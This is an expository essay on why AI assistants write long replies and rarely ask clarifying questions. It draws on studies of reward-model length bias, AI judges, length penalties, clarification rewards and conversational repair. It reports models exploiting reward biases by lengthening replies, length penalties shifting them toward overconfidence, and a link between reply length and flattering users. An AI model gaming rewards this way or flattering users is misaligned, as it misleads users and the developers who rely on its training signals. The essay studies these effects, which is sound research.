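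Neither model needed longer replies to score well with the judges. On Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's replies, while GR³ left it almost unchanged and scored higher. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training made the smaller model's replies 2.7 times as long and lowered its score.

The reward model in these experiments was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of those trained on curated data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four others on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose version of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

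An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when that answer was concise, but did much better when it was verbose. The four newer models were more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one if the right one was verbose, so efforts to remove the preference for length seem to have gone too far.

The same Skywork model gave long answers to maths problems lower scores and, in Li and colleagues' experiment, doubled the length of chat replies. Both can be true if β varies with the type of prompt. On RewardBench2, a broader test set that includes chat and safety as well as reasoning, Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork model's scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27). Some of that may be because the longer answers were better. But a developer who tested this reward model only on maths would have expected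 it to make replies shorter.

### AI judges of text and speech

Studies of recent AI judges disagree about how much length affects them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of replies from the benchmark MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011) for every judge.

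*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a strong preference for longer answers in three of the five judges it tested. The test used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the fair verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12.

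All five of these judges were also in Norman and colleagues' study, where none had a correlation above 0.004. The studies most likely disagree because they used different kinds of pairs. Replies from different models vary in accuracy and relevance as well as length, so a judge can choose between them for reasons other than length. Soumik's pairs differed in little besides length. Norman and colleagues also gave their judges only one set of instructions, and other instructions might produce different results. During training, a judge often compares replies that one model wrote to the same prompt. Those replies may be similar in quality, so Soumik's figures could be the better guide to how judges behave in training.

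When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, each of the five judges chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time. He also found a larger bias towards formatting. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings, bullet points and other markup over plain prose with the same content, but two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time. Headings and lists take up room on the screen, so this bias could make replies look longer even if the judges ignored the number of words.

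In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) turned text chats into speech and had audio models judge the replies. When people had rated two replies as tied and one was at least five tokens longer, every model tended to favour the longer one, and this tendency was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

However, the people had rated the original text, so the two replies were equally good to read. Someone who had to listen to both might well prefer the shorter one, which would make the judges' error larger than the test showed. Manakul and colleagues note that the bias did little harm to their ranking of whole systems, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data. It could do more harm in training, where small differences between similar replies determine what the model learns.

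### Other reasons for long replies

Replies may also grow because longer replies are often better. The worked example assumed that length and quality were unrelated. Suppose instead that there is no length bias (β = 0), that quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that its correlation with length is 0.5. The average length then rises by the covariance of length and quality divided by η, which is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 / 0.1 = 100 tokens. Growth in length during training therefore does not by itself show that a reward model is biased toward length.

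*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities like correctness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the reply. To test the split, the researchers had models write in different styles, one full of trivia and tangents and another that went deeply into the question. On this view, judges prefer longer replies because those replies usually contain more information.

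That may be right, but the information may be no use to the person who asked. The 300 words about rice contained a lot of information, on topics from weevils to storage jars. A judge comparing complete replies could reasonably give credit for that, but the person with the leftovers would not.

In an early attempt to remove the bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced their web-question data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. The model had relied on length for much of its accuracy, but the experiment does not show whether length predicted choices because people overrated long answers or because the long answers were better. Information alone does not explain the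 newer results, though, since GR³ matched or beat the scores of much longer replies and three of Soumik's judges favoured expanded answers that should have tied.

Uncertainty may also lengthen replies. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) observes that people who are unsure of an answer tend to use more words, and proposes that language models do something similar, which it calls verbosity compensation. Its remedy is to have the weakest of several models answer first and a stronger one take over if the reply is too verbose.

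Some figures in *R²PO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, fit this explanation. On 100 school maths problems, the base model's correct answers averaged 212 tokens and its incorrect ones 281. Hard problems take more working and are also easier to get wrong, so the gap does not prove that uncertainty was the cause.

The same paper describes a cause in the training algorithm. GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, compares several replies to one prompt and makes the better ones more likely. A common version spreads the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, so each token in a longer wrong answer is penalized less. After 100 steps of this training, the incorrect answers had grown to 295 tokens, while the correct ones stayed at 212. A program checks whether the final answer is right in this kind of training, so a judge's preference for length plays no part. However,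 much of the text is working that an assistant may hide from the user, so the visible reply may not get longer.

Most of these training experiments used small open models, so they cannot show which of the causes, if any, explains the length of the leading assistants' replies.

### Length penalties and length-controlled scores

The simplest correction is to subtract points for length, so the score becomes r − αL. In the worked example, α = 0.002 cancels the bias exactly. Setting α = 0.003 would make replies 100 tokens shorter than they were before training. Developers don't know β, and it seems to vary between types of prompt, so a single penalty is likely to be too weak for some questions and too strong for others.

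Early attempts to penalise length during training often failed. In two of Singhal and colleagues' three settings, a length penalty did not improve the reward. In the dialogues it cut replies from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred the shorter replies to those of the model trained without the penalty only 44 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues had more success building a penalty into direct preference optimisation. Compared with unpenalised models of the same average length, their models had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries.

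Li and colleagues argue that subtraction has a basic flaw, because a bad reply can still earn points by being short. In their tests, subtracting a length penalty caused replies to shrink quickly and quality to fall, whatever the strength of the penalty. GR³ multiplies instead. It keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and multiplies each by

1 / (1 + 0.33 · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the length of the reply and ℓ̄ is the average length of the replies to that prompt. A reply of average length keeps about 75 per cent of its reward, and one half as long keeps about 86 per cent. Halving the length of an excellent reply with a reward of 0.9 therefore gains it about 0.10, while doing the same to a poor one with a reward of 0.1 gains only 0.01. Because the comparison is with other replies to the same prompt, a question that needs a long answer can still get one. The strength of the penalty matters here as well,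 and when Li and colleagues raised the 0.33 to 1, replies became much shorter but improved less over the original model.

Researchers can also correct for length when they compare finished models. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare each model's replies with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its replies longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjusted win rate to prevent this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then estimates what the win rate would have been if the lengths had been equal. In the worked example, the longer reply's win rate would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

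According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for length raised the correlation between its rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies, from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjusted score can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23 and 29 per cent just by asking it for different lengths. It also argues that many questions have no single right length, and that tests should state how long the answer ought to be.

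A third approach removes the length component from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a reply. Fein and colleagues averaged these activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that tracks verbosity. They then subtracted the part of each new reply's activations that lay along that direction. This cut the correlation between score and length on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but raised it slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for the Skywork model, which had been penalising verbose maths answers. Average accuracy across the five reward models hardly changed, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

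### Reward bias substitution

A reward model can have several biases, and when one is corrected, the model being trained can still exploit the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same Skywork reward model Li and colleagues used, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each version four times.

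The heaviest length penalty cut average reply length from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so an evaluation based on multiple-choice questions would not have shown this decline. The versions without a penalty did not decline in this way, which rules out preference training in general as the cause.

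Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" use extra tokens, and that reward models already tend to score them lower. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in all five of their reward models. Adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. A length penalty discourages hedging further. However, the loss of hedges may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. Some of the missing tokens could have been reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer, in which case the penalty would have reduced accuracy directly as well as shifting the bias.

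Reply length may be tied to flattery as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also looked at 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery, although in the training experiment the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave in to users.

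Standard tests can miss these side effects because they score a fixed collection of replies, while training produces new ones. One published correction estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. On prompts from AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but those figures pool replies to many different prompts. A system that picks the best of several replies compares replies to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, they found that the four newest reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction. In three of the four, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

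They also prove that no score on a fixed collection of replies can always show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias elsewhere or removed something useful, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. To distinguish these outcomes, testers have to train a model or select replies with the corrected reward model, then measure the resulting replies, including features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported in enough detail to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it.

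The same doubt applies to GR³, because Li and colleagues' main results for chat are benchmark scores and token counts, which would not reveal whether a model had become more overconfident as its replies got shorter. Multiplying rewards may avoid the problem that Lamparth and colleagues found with subtraction, but testing this would require measuring confidence and factual accuracy. For future corrections, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user) in the trained model's own replies, although this would only rule out a shift to the features tracked.

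## Why assistants answer before they ask

Even a reward model with no length bias could train an assistant to answer at length when it should ask what the user meant. Judges usually compare single replies without seeing the rest of the conversation, so they have trouble telling whether a question would improve the next reply, and a complete answer looks better than a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that judging single replies is why assistants tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer that.

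### A request with two readings

Suppose someone types, "Help me write to my landlord about the deposit." They may have moved out and want the money back, or they may be moving in and want to pay in instalments. Say the first reading is right 60 per cent of the time. The assistant can write the refund letter, write both letters, or ask which one the user needs.

Under a one-reply reward, the judge sees only the request and the first reply. Suppose judges give 1 point for the letter they had in mind, 0 for the other letter, 0.8 for both together and 0.3 for a question. If judges read the request the way users do, the refund letter averages 0.6, the pair of letters 0.8 and the question 0.3. These judges have no length bias, since they deduct points for a surplus letter, but the longest reply still scores highest. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, the pair's 0.5-point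 lead over the question multiplies the odds that the assistant writes both letters rather than asking by exp(5), or about 150.

A whole-conversation reward is based on the outcome instead. Suppose the user always ends up with the right letter, which is worth 1 point. Each extra turn the user has to take subtracts 0.1, and each unwanted letter they have to read subtracts 0.2. A wrong guess then scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. If 60% of guesses are right, guessing averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

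| First reply | One-reply reward | Whole-conversation reward |
|---|---|---|
| The refund letter | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Both letters | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A question | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Asking goes from last place to first, though only just. To see when it wins, let p be the chance that the likelier reading is right, c the cost of an extra turn, and d the cost of reading an unwanted letter. Guessing averages 1 − (1 − p)(c + d), writing both letters scores 1 − d, and asking scores 1 − c. Asking is therefore best when

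c < d(1 − p)/p

Here the limit is about 0.13, just above the assumed cost of 0.1. If 90 per cent of the people who typed this request wanted their deposit back, the limit would fall to about 0.02 and the assistant should write the refund letter without asking. For the question about rice, one short line can cover both dry and cooked rice, so d is tiny and giving both answers is better than asking a question.

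### How people check that they understand each other

Finding out which letter someone needs is an example of grounding, the work of establishing mutual understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare it to playing a piano duet. The pianists have to play the same piece and keep time with each other, and they could not start without common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. People in conversation update their common ground from moment to moment.

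In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort. On that view, a question is worth asking if it saves the two of them more work than it causes. Davies (2006) tested this idea on dialogue data and found stronger support for the less cooperative idea that speakers minimise their own effort. This might be why people send assistants short, vague requests.

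Brennan explains in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people who write emails or letters say more before checking that they have been understood than people who talk do, because handing over the turn takes more effort. If an extra turn also takes more effort in a typed chat than in speech, fewer questions are worth asking there.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people, using 100 conversations from each of three collections. In the first, people gave emotional support. In the second, teachers taught English. In the third, paid online workers tried to persuade fellow workers to donate some of their pay to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled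 both versions for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one of these. In the emotional support chats, 27.9 per cent of the human messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8 per cent of the model's. Only 3.1 per cent of the human messages contained a clarifying question, and none of the model's did. In the English lessons, the rates of follow-up questions were almost the same (12.0 and 11.6 per cent). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant asks questions.

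In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of real conversations with assistants, from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, while the people playing assistants did so in 5 per cent.

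The same study reports that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. That figure compares the models, which clarified in 2 per cent of turns, with their own users, who clarified in 6 per cent. People playing assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns, so the figure is not evidence that a human assistant would have asked more clarifying questions. Models and human assistants did differ in follow-up questions. Users asked about 16 times as many of these as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. All these comparisons are rough because the tasks in the three collections were not the same.

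Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called Rifts from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat. They trained a forecasting model on how users had continued their conversations, and used it to sort the prompts by whether the best reply would be a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed, but only 2 per cent of the time when one was.

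The answer key is debatable, though, because it comes from forecasts rather than from asking users whether they wanted a clarifying question. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a prompt that needs clarification, but many people who type that would prefer a list of causes.

### What happens after an early answer

The deposit example assumed that an assistant always recovers from a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when the details of a task arrive gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six tasks, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each one into pieces.

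In one of the maths problems, the assistant has to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the numbers later, revealing at most one piece of information per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

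Scores fell by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models, and performance suffered even when an instruction was split into just two pieces. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. Most of the decline was in consistency. A model's good runs were only 16 per cent worse than before, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

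In the programming and maths tasks, conversations had an average score of 30.9 when the assistant first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think early answers contain guesses about the missing details, which the model then fails to drop. Answers also tended to grow with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those written from a full instruction. Earlier answers were associated with lower scores for all 15 models. However, the comparison did not adjust for the difficulty of the problem, and some problems may both prompt a quick guess and be hard to solve.

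The evidence on long replies is better controlled because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than the runs with the longest. The exception was writing commands for other software. However, some of the difference may arise because failure led to longer replies. A conversation stopped as soon as the assistant was right, and answers grew longer with each attempt, so failing conversations had more opportunity for long replies.

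Guessing does worse if the assistant recovers poorly from its mistakes. If it gets the letter right only 80 per cent of the time after a wrong guess, guessing averages 0.80 instead of 0.88, well below the 0.90 for asking. Like guessing, asking spreads the information over two turns, which could do some harm, but it leaves no wrong letter in the conversation for the model to build on.

Users can recover some of the lost performance by starting again with a full statement of their request. When the simulated user ended by repeating every piece of the instruction in one message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it had the full instruction from the start.

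Laban's team has since repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank only from 39 to 33 per cent, though some models lost just 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) blames a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability in the models. An experiment in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) supports the claim about ability. The researchers trained small open models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as the same models would respond to the whole instruction. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message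 performance without help from a stronger model.

### Rewards that look ahead

If single-reply judgements are the problem, developers could judge a reply by what happens after it. Zhang and colleagues did this for short factual questions that have several defensible answers, such as questions about "football", which means different sports to different people. They simulated a group of users who asked the same question but each expected a different answer. If the assistant asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the assistant then gave a final answer. They scored the clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they expected. They scored a direct answer the same way, without the extra turn, and preferred it when the scores were tied.

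The researchers trained three small models to ask good questions. When they ranked the candidate questions with an ordinary reward model, trained on single replies, the final answers scored 28 to 31 on F1, a measure of how well they matched the expected ones. When they used simulated turns to rank the questions, the answers scored 33 to 37. Models that could choose whether to ask did so about 60 per cent of the time and scored 24 to 29, still better than the 21 to 25 scored by models that always answered straight away.

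These gains may be overstated because the simulated users, unlike real ones, knew the answers they were looking for. The researchers threw out any user reply that contained the expected answer, but subtler hints could have remained. With Llama 2, asking for clarification raised the score from 25 to 38 even on questions that annotators had found unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions are useful in general, but hints in the replies would also raise the score.

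CollabLLM extends the method to longer tasks such as writing documents and code. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, calculate the reward for a reply as follows:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply at some point in a conversation.
2. A second language model, which has a hidden goal and instructions to behave like a user, carries on the conversation with the assistant for a few turns.
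3. The system scores the whole conversation as S + J − min(λT, 1). S measures success at the task, J is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was (from 0 to 1), T is the number of tokens the user had to read and write, and λ is the price of each token.
4. The system averages the scores over the possible continuations it has sampled, and this average is the candidate's reward.
5. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

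The formula directly penalises long replies, by up to 1 point. In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how it should treat capitals or common words. One candidate reply supplies the code and makes those choices without asking, while another first asks about the user's requirements. A judge that scored each reply on its own rated the code as more helpful, but the reward based on simulated turns was much higher for the questions.

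Wu and colleagues then paid 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to write a document with one of three assistants. All three used the small model Llama-3.1-8B. One was the original model, one was the original told to ask questions, and one had the CollabLLM training. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original. They also finished 15.6 per cent sooner than with the assistant told to ask questions. One participant said that assistant "asked me the same questions over and over".

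Everyone in the study had to take at least eight turns on a writing task for which they had only a rough plan. Those conditions favour an assistant that asks questions, and the study doesn't show how people would react if they wanted one quick answer. The training also made the model ask more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 28 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 16 and 10 per cent for the original model.

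### Whether post-training is the cause

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training, including preference training. The most direct evidence that it discourages questions comes from the *Grounding Gaps* study. Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the usual two stages, fine-tuning on example conversations and then preference training. They tested ten saved versions from each stage on the emotional support conversations, comparing where the model used questions and acknowledgements with where people did. Fine-tuning had no clear effect on how closely the two matched, but the match got steadily worse during preference training, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

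The effect on the model's questions and acknowledgements was less consistent. Follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements became more common and clarifying questions stayed below 1 per cent. In a separate set of models trained on human feedback, the rate of all three fell by an average of 7 or 12 per cent, depending on the training algorithm.

One likely reason is the preference data used to train assistants. In UltraFeedback, the machine-made dataset used to train Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Some of the rejected questions may have been pointless, but a model trained on these pairs would still learn that replies with questions tend to be rejected.

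Post-training can give versions of the same base model different conversational habits. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (June 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B that different developers had post-trained in different ways. The models replied to forum posts and to each other. When they answered the version trained by Meta, the share of replies containing a hedge such as "perhaps" ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, depending on which model was replying. One version, trained to imitate a reasoning model, hedged in 34 per cent of its replies to a copy of itself but in 16 per cent of its replies to two of the others.

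This evidence about asking is only indirect, because the study counted hedging words and did not measure clarifying questions. Its detector for repair also agreed with an AI judge hardly more often than chance. Each recipe combines an algorithm, a dataset and formatting habits, so we cannot tell from the results which of these matters.

Different training can make models ask more. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model for asking useful questions before a writing task, which raised its score from 0.50 to 0.65. Fine-tuning the same model on example conversations instead lowered its score slightly, to 0.46.

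Preference training is probably only part of the explanation. Shaikh and colleagues point out in *Rifts* that models already lean towards following instructions before anyone trains them to, perhaps because so much of the text they learn from is instructions. Developers' written instructions to the assistant can also discourage it from asking questions, but the researchers could not see the ones that Bing Chat used.

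### Users who want the answer now

Many people dislike being questioned by software. If someone requests a pancake recipe and the assistant asks how thick they like their pancakes, they may well close the window. Most conversations in WildChat consisted of one prompt and one reply, so a question would have doubled their length. Questions can also draw out private information. For example, a person who wanted a letter about a deposit may end up explaining why they are short of money.

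An assistant that asks more often does not necessarily ask at better moments. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, the share of its emotional support messages with a follow-up question rose from 11 to 42 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for human supporters, but its timing still matched theirs poorly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which weighs success against the number of extra turns, also found that highly accurate models are not always good at choosing when to ask.

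Asking first also has a mixed effect on users' control. A question gives the turn back to the user before the assistant has written much, when steering makes the most difference. But a question is also an initiation, because it determines what the user has to respond to next. A user who has to answer five questions before getting a letter takes more turns but doesn't necessarily gain any control.

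An assistant can often avoid the choice by stating its guess at the top of the reply. If the refund letter begins "I've assumed you have moved out", a user who is moving in can stop reading after one line. That might reduce the penalty for an unwanted letter from 0.2 to 0.02, and guessing would then average 0.95, compared with 0.90 for asking. However, if the assistant recovers from only 80 per cent of its wrong guesses, the average drops to 0.87 and asking is better again. For requests like this one, the case for asking first depends more on how well the assistant recovers from a wrong guess than on how much users dislike questions.

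## What long replies do to the correction of misunderstandings

When an assistant guesses wrong, the user has to correct it. People often correct each other in conversation, usually within a few words of the mistake. A long reply may make this harder because the mistake can come long before the user has a chance to object, and other advice may depend on it.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

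Schegloff and colleagues distinguished starting a repair from completing it, because one person often does the first and another the second. In their terms, "self" is the person whose talk contains the trouble and "other" is anyone else. That gives four types, all of which occur in their recordings:

- Self-initiated self-repair: a speaker says "this year" and immediately changes it to "I mean this quarter".
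- Other-initiated self-repair: Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was."
- Self-initiated other-repair: a speaker can't think of a writer's first name and says so, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- Other-initiated other-repair: one speaker says a group was "just playing around", and the other puts in "fooling around".

Speakers can repair their own talk during the turn, in the short gap after it, or in their next turn, once someone has responded. Other people nearly always start a repair in the turn right after the trouble. The opportunity for repair therefore lasts three turns, including the one that contains the trouble.

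When a friend's answer shows that a question was unclear, the person who asked can clarify it in the third turn, for example by saying "No, the cooked stuff." In one of the recordings, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. The other speaker points at several, and Annie explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes similar corrections that students sent to ChatGPT, such as "no i mean without using boolean".

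Listeners who know the right word tend to let the speaker say it. In one conversation, Ken calls a waitress a "waider", Al asks "Wait-er?" and Ken answers "Waitress, sorry." Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a pattern in how people organise talk, regardless of what the individuals want. Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they often soften it, as in "Quail, I think". Adults seem to correct children more freely, and perhaps anyone else who is still learning.

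Listeners often wait a moment after a speaker finishes before raising a problem, which gives the speaker one more chance to fix it. Waiting doesn't help in a text chat, because a finished reply doesn't change.

Whether a reply has two sentences or 25, the user gets one turn to respond and must use that turn to deal with every problem in the reply.

### How often people start repairs

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) counted the repairs that listeners started in 48.5 hours of informal conversation between friends and relatives, across 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

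Reading 400 words aloud at 150 words a minute takes about 2.7 minutes, and ordinary conversation of that length would contain about two of these repairs. The comparison is rough, because some repairs deal with noise or inattention, and a reader who loses track can reread the sentence.

Listeners started repairs in three main ways: asking an open question ("Huh?"), asking about one part ("Who?"), or offering their own understanding for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). They generally chose the most specific form they could, which takes more effort from them and less from the speaker.

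When nothing else made the talk hard to follow, an estimated 39 per cent of repairs began with an open question such as "Huh?". The estimate fell to 31 per cent if the turn containing the trouble was relatively long, and to 16 per cent if other talk came between the trouble and the repair. Dingemanse and colleagues suggest that "Huh?" normally points to whatever came just before it, and that listeners may also have had more time to work out what they missed. In *When Problems Pass Us By*, Benjamin (2012) studied how starting a repair with "you mean" can help to locate trouble from earlier in the talk.

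These results suggest that length and distance shift the work of locating a problem onto the listener. However, they describe only how people start a repair once they have decided to, so they don't show that long turns discourage people from starting one. A long turn at a family meal is also much shorter than 400 words.

The medium may also affect how often people correct misunderstandings. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), Corti and Gillespie found in 2016 that people started fewer repairs through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew a machine had produced the words. A low rate of correction in chats with assistants would therefore not be enough to show that long replies discourage correction.

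### The same mistake in 30 words and in 400

The proposed mechanism is easiest to see in an example. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers.

Someone types, "I'm making chilli for 12 on Saturday. How much mince do I need?" They mean 12 noon, and there will be four people. The assistant takes 12 to be the number of guests and replies in 30 words:

"For 12 people, you'll need 1.5 kg of mince (125 g each), four onions, six tins of beans, six tins of tomatoes and two big pans."

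Now suppose the assistant opens with the same 30 words and adds 370 more. It gives a full shopping list, a method for cooking in two pans, quantities of rice, advice on spices, and a timetable for serving dinner at seven.

| What the user must do | After 30 words | After 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mistake | Notice "12 people" in the first sentence | Notice the same words, or spot something odd later, such as dinner at seven, and trace it back |
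| Name it | "No, 12 noon. There are four of us." | The same, provided the user has seen that both the number of guests and the time are wrong |
| Judge what depends on it | Everything | The shopping list, pans, rice and timetable, but not the choice of spices |
| Get a new version | Let a new short reply replace the old one | Ask for a complete rewrite, or for changes to particular parts |
| Check the new version | 5 items | About 15 items, including the time of the meal |

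The first two steps need not be any harder with the long reply. A user who catches "12 people" can stop reading and type the same correction. But the corrected reply then takes longer to read. At 240 words a minute, reading the original and corrected replies in full takes 15 seconds if they are short and 200 seconds if they are long.

A longer reply also has more places where the mistake can remain. Suppose the assistant has a 95 per cent chance of updating each affected item correctly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays wrong is about 23 per cent for the short reply, which has five such items (1 − 0.95⁵), and about 54 per cent for the long one, which has fifteen (1 − 0.95¹⁵). An assistant that recalculated everything from the new number of guests would do much better, because its errors would not be independent. One that patched the old text, as the models in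 Laban and colleagues' experiments seemed to do, might do worse.

A series of short replies would let the user correct the number of guests before the assistant wrote the shopping list or the timetable, though some of this work would remain if the user wanted both anyway.

### How models respond when users challenge them

The example assumes that the assistant accepts corrections. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, tested this assumption with 2,511 school maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. The right response to an unsolvable problem, such as one about rows that each contain minus six crayons, is to say that it has no answer.

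After each model's first reply, a script challenged it in three separate versions of the conversation:

1. "Are you sure?" signals trouble without saying where it is.
2. "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?" names the likely source.
3. "Shouldn't it be 36?" also proposes a replacement, and the researchers chose 36 because it was never the right answer.

The table gives the results for the solvable problems. Each range covers the three forms of challenge.

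| Model | Correct first answers it kept | Wrong first answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | 62% at best |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

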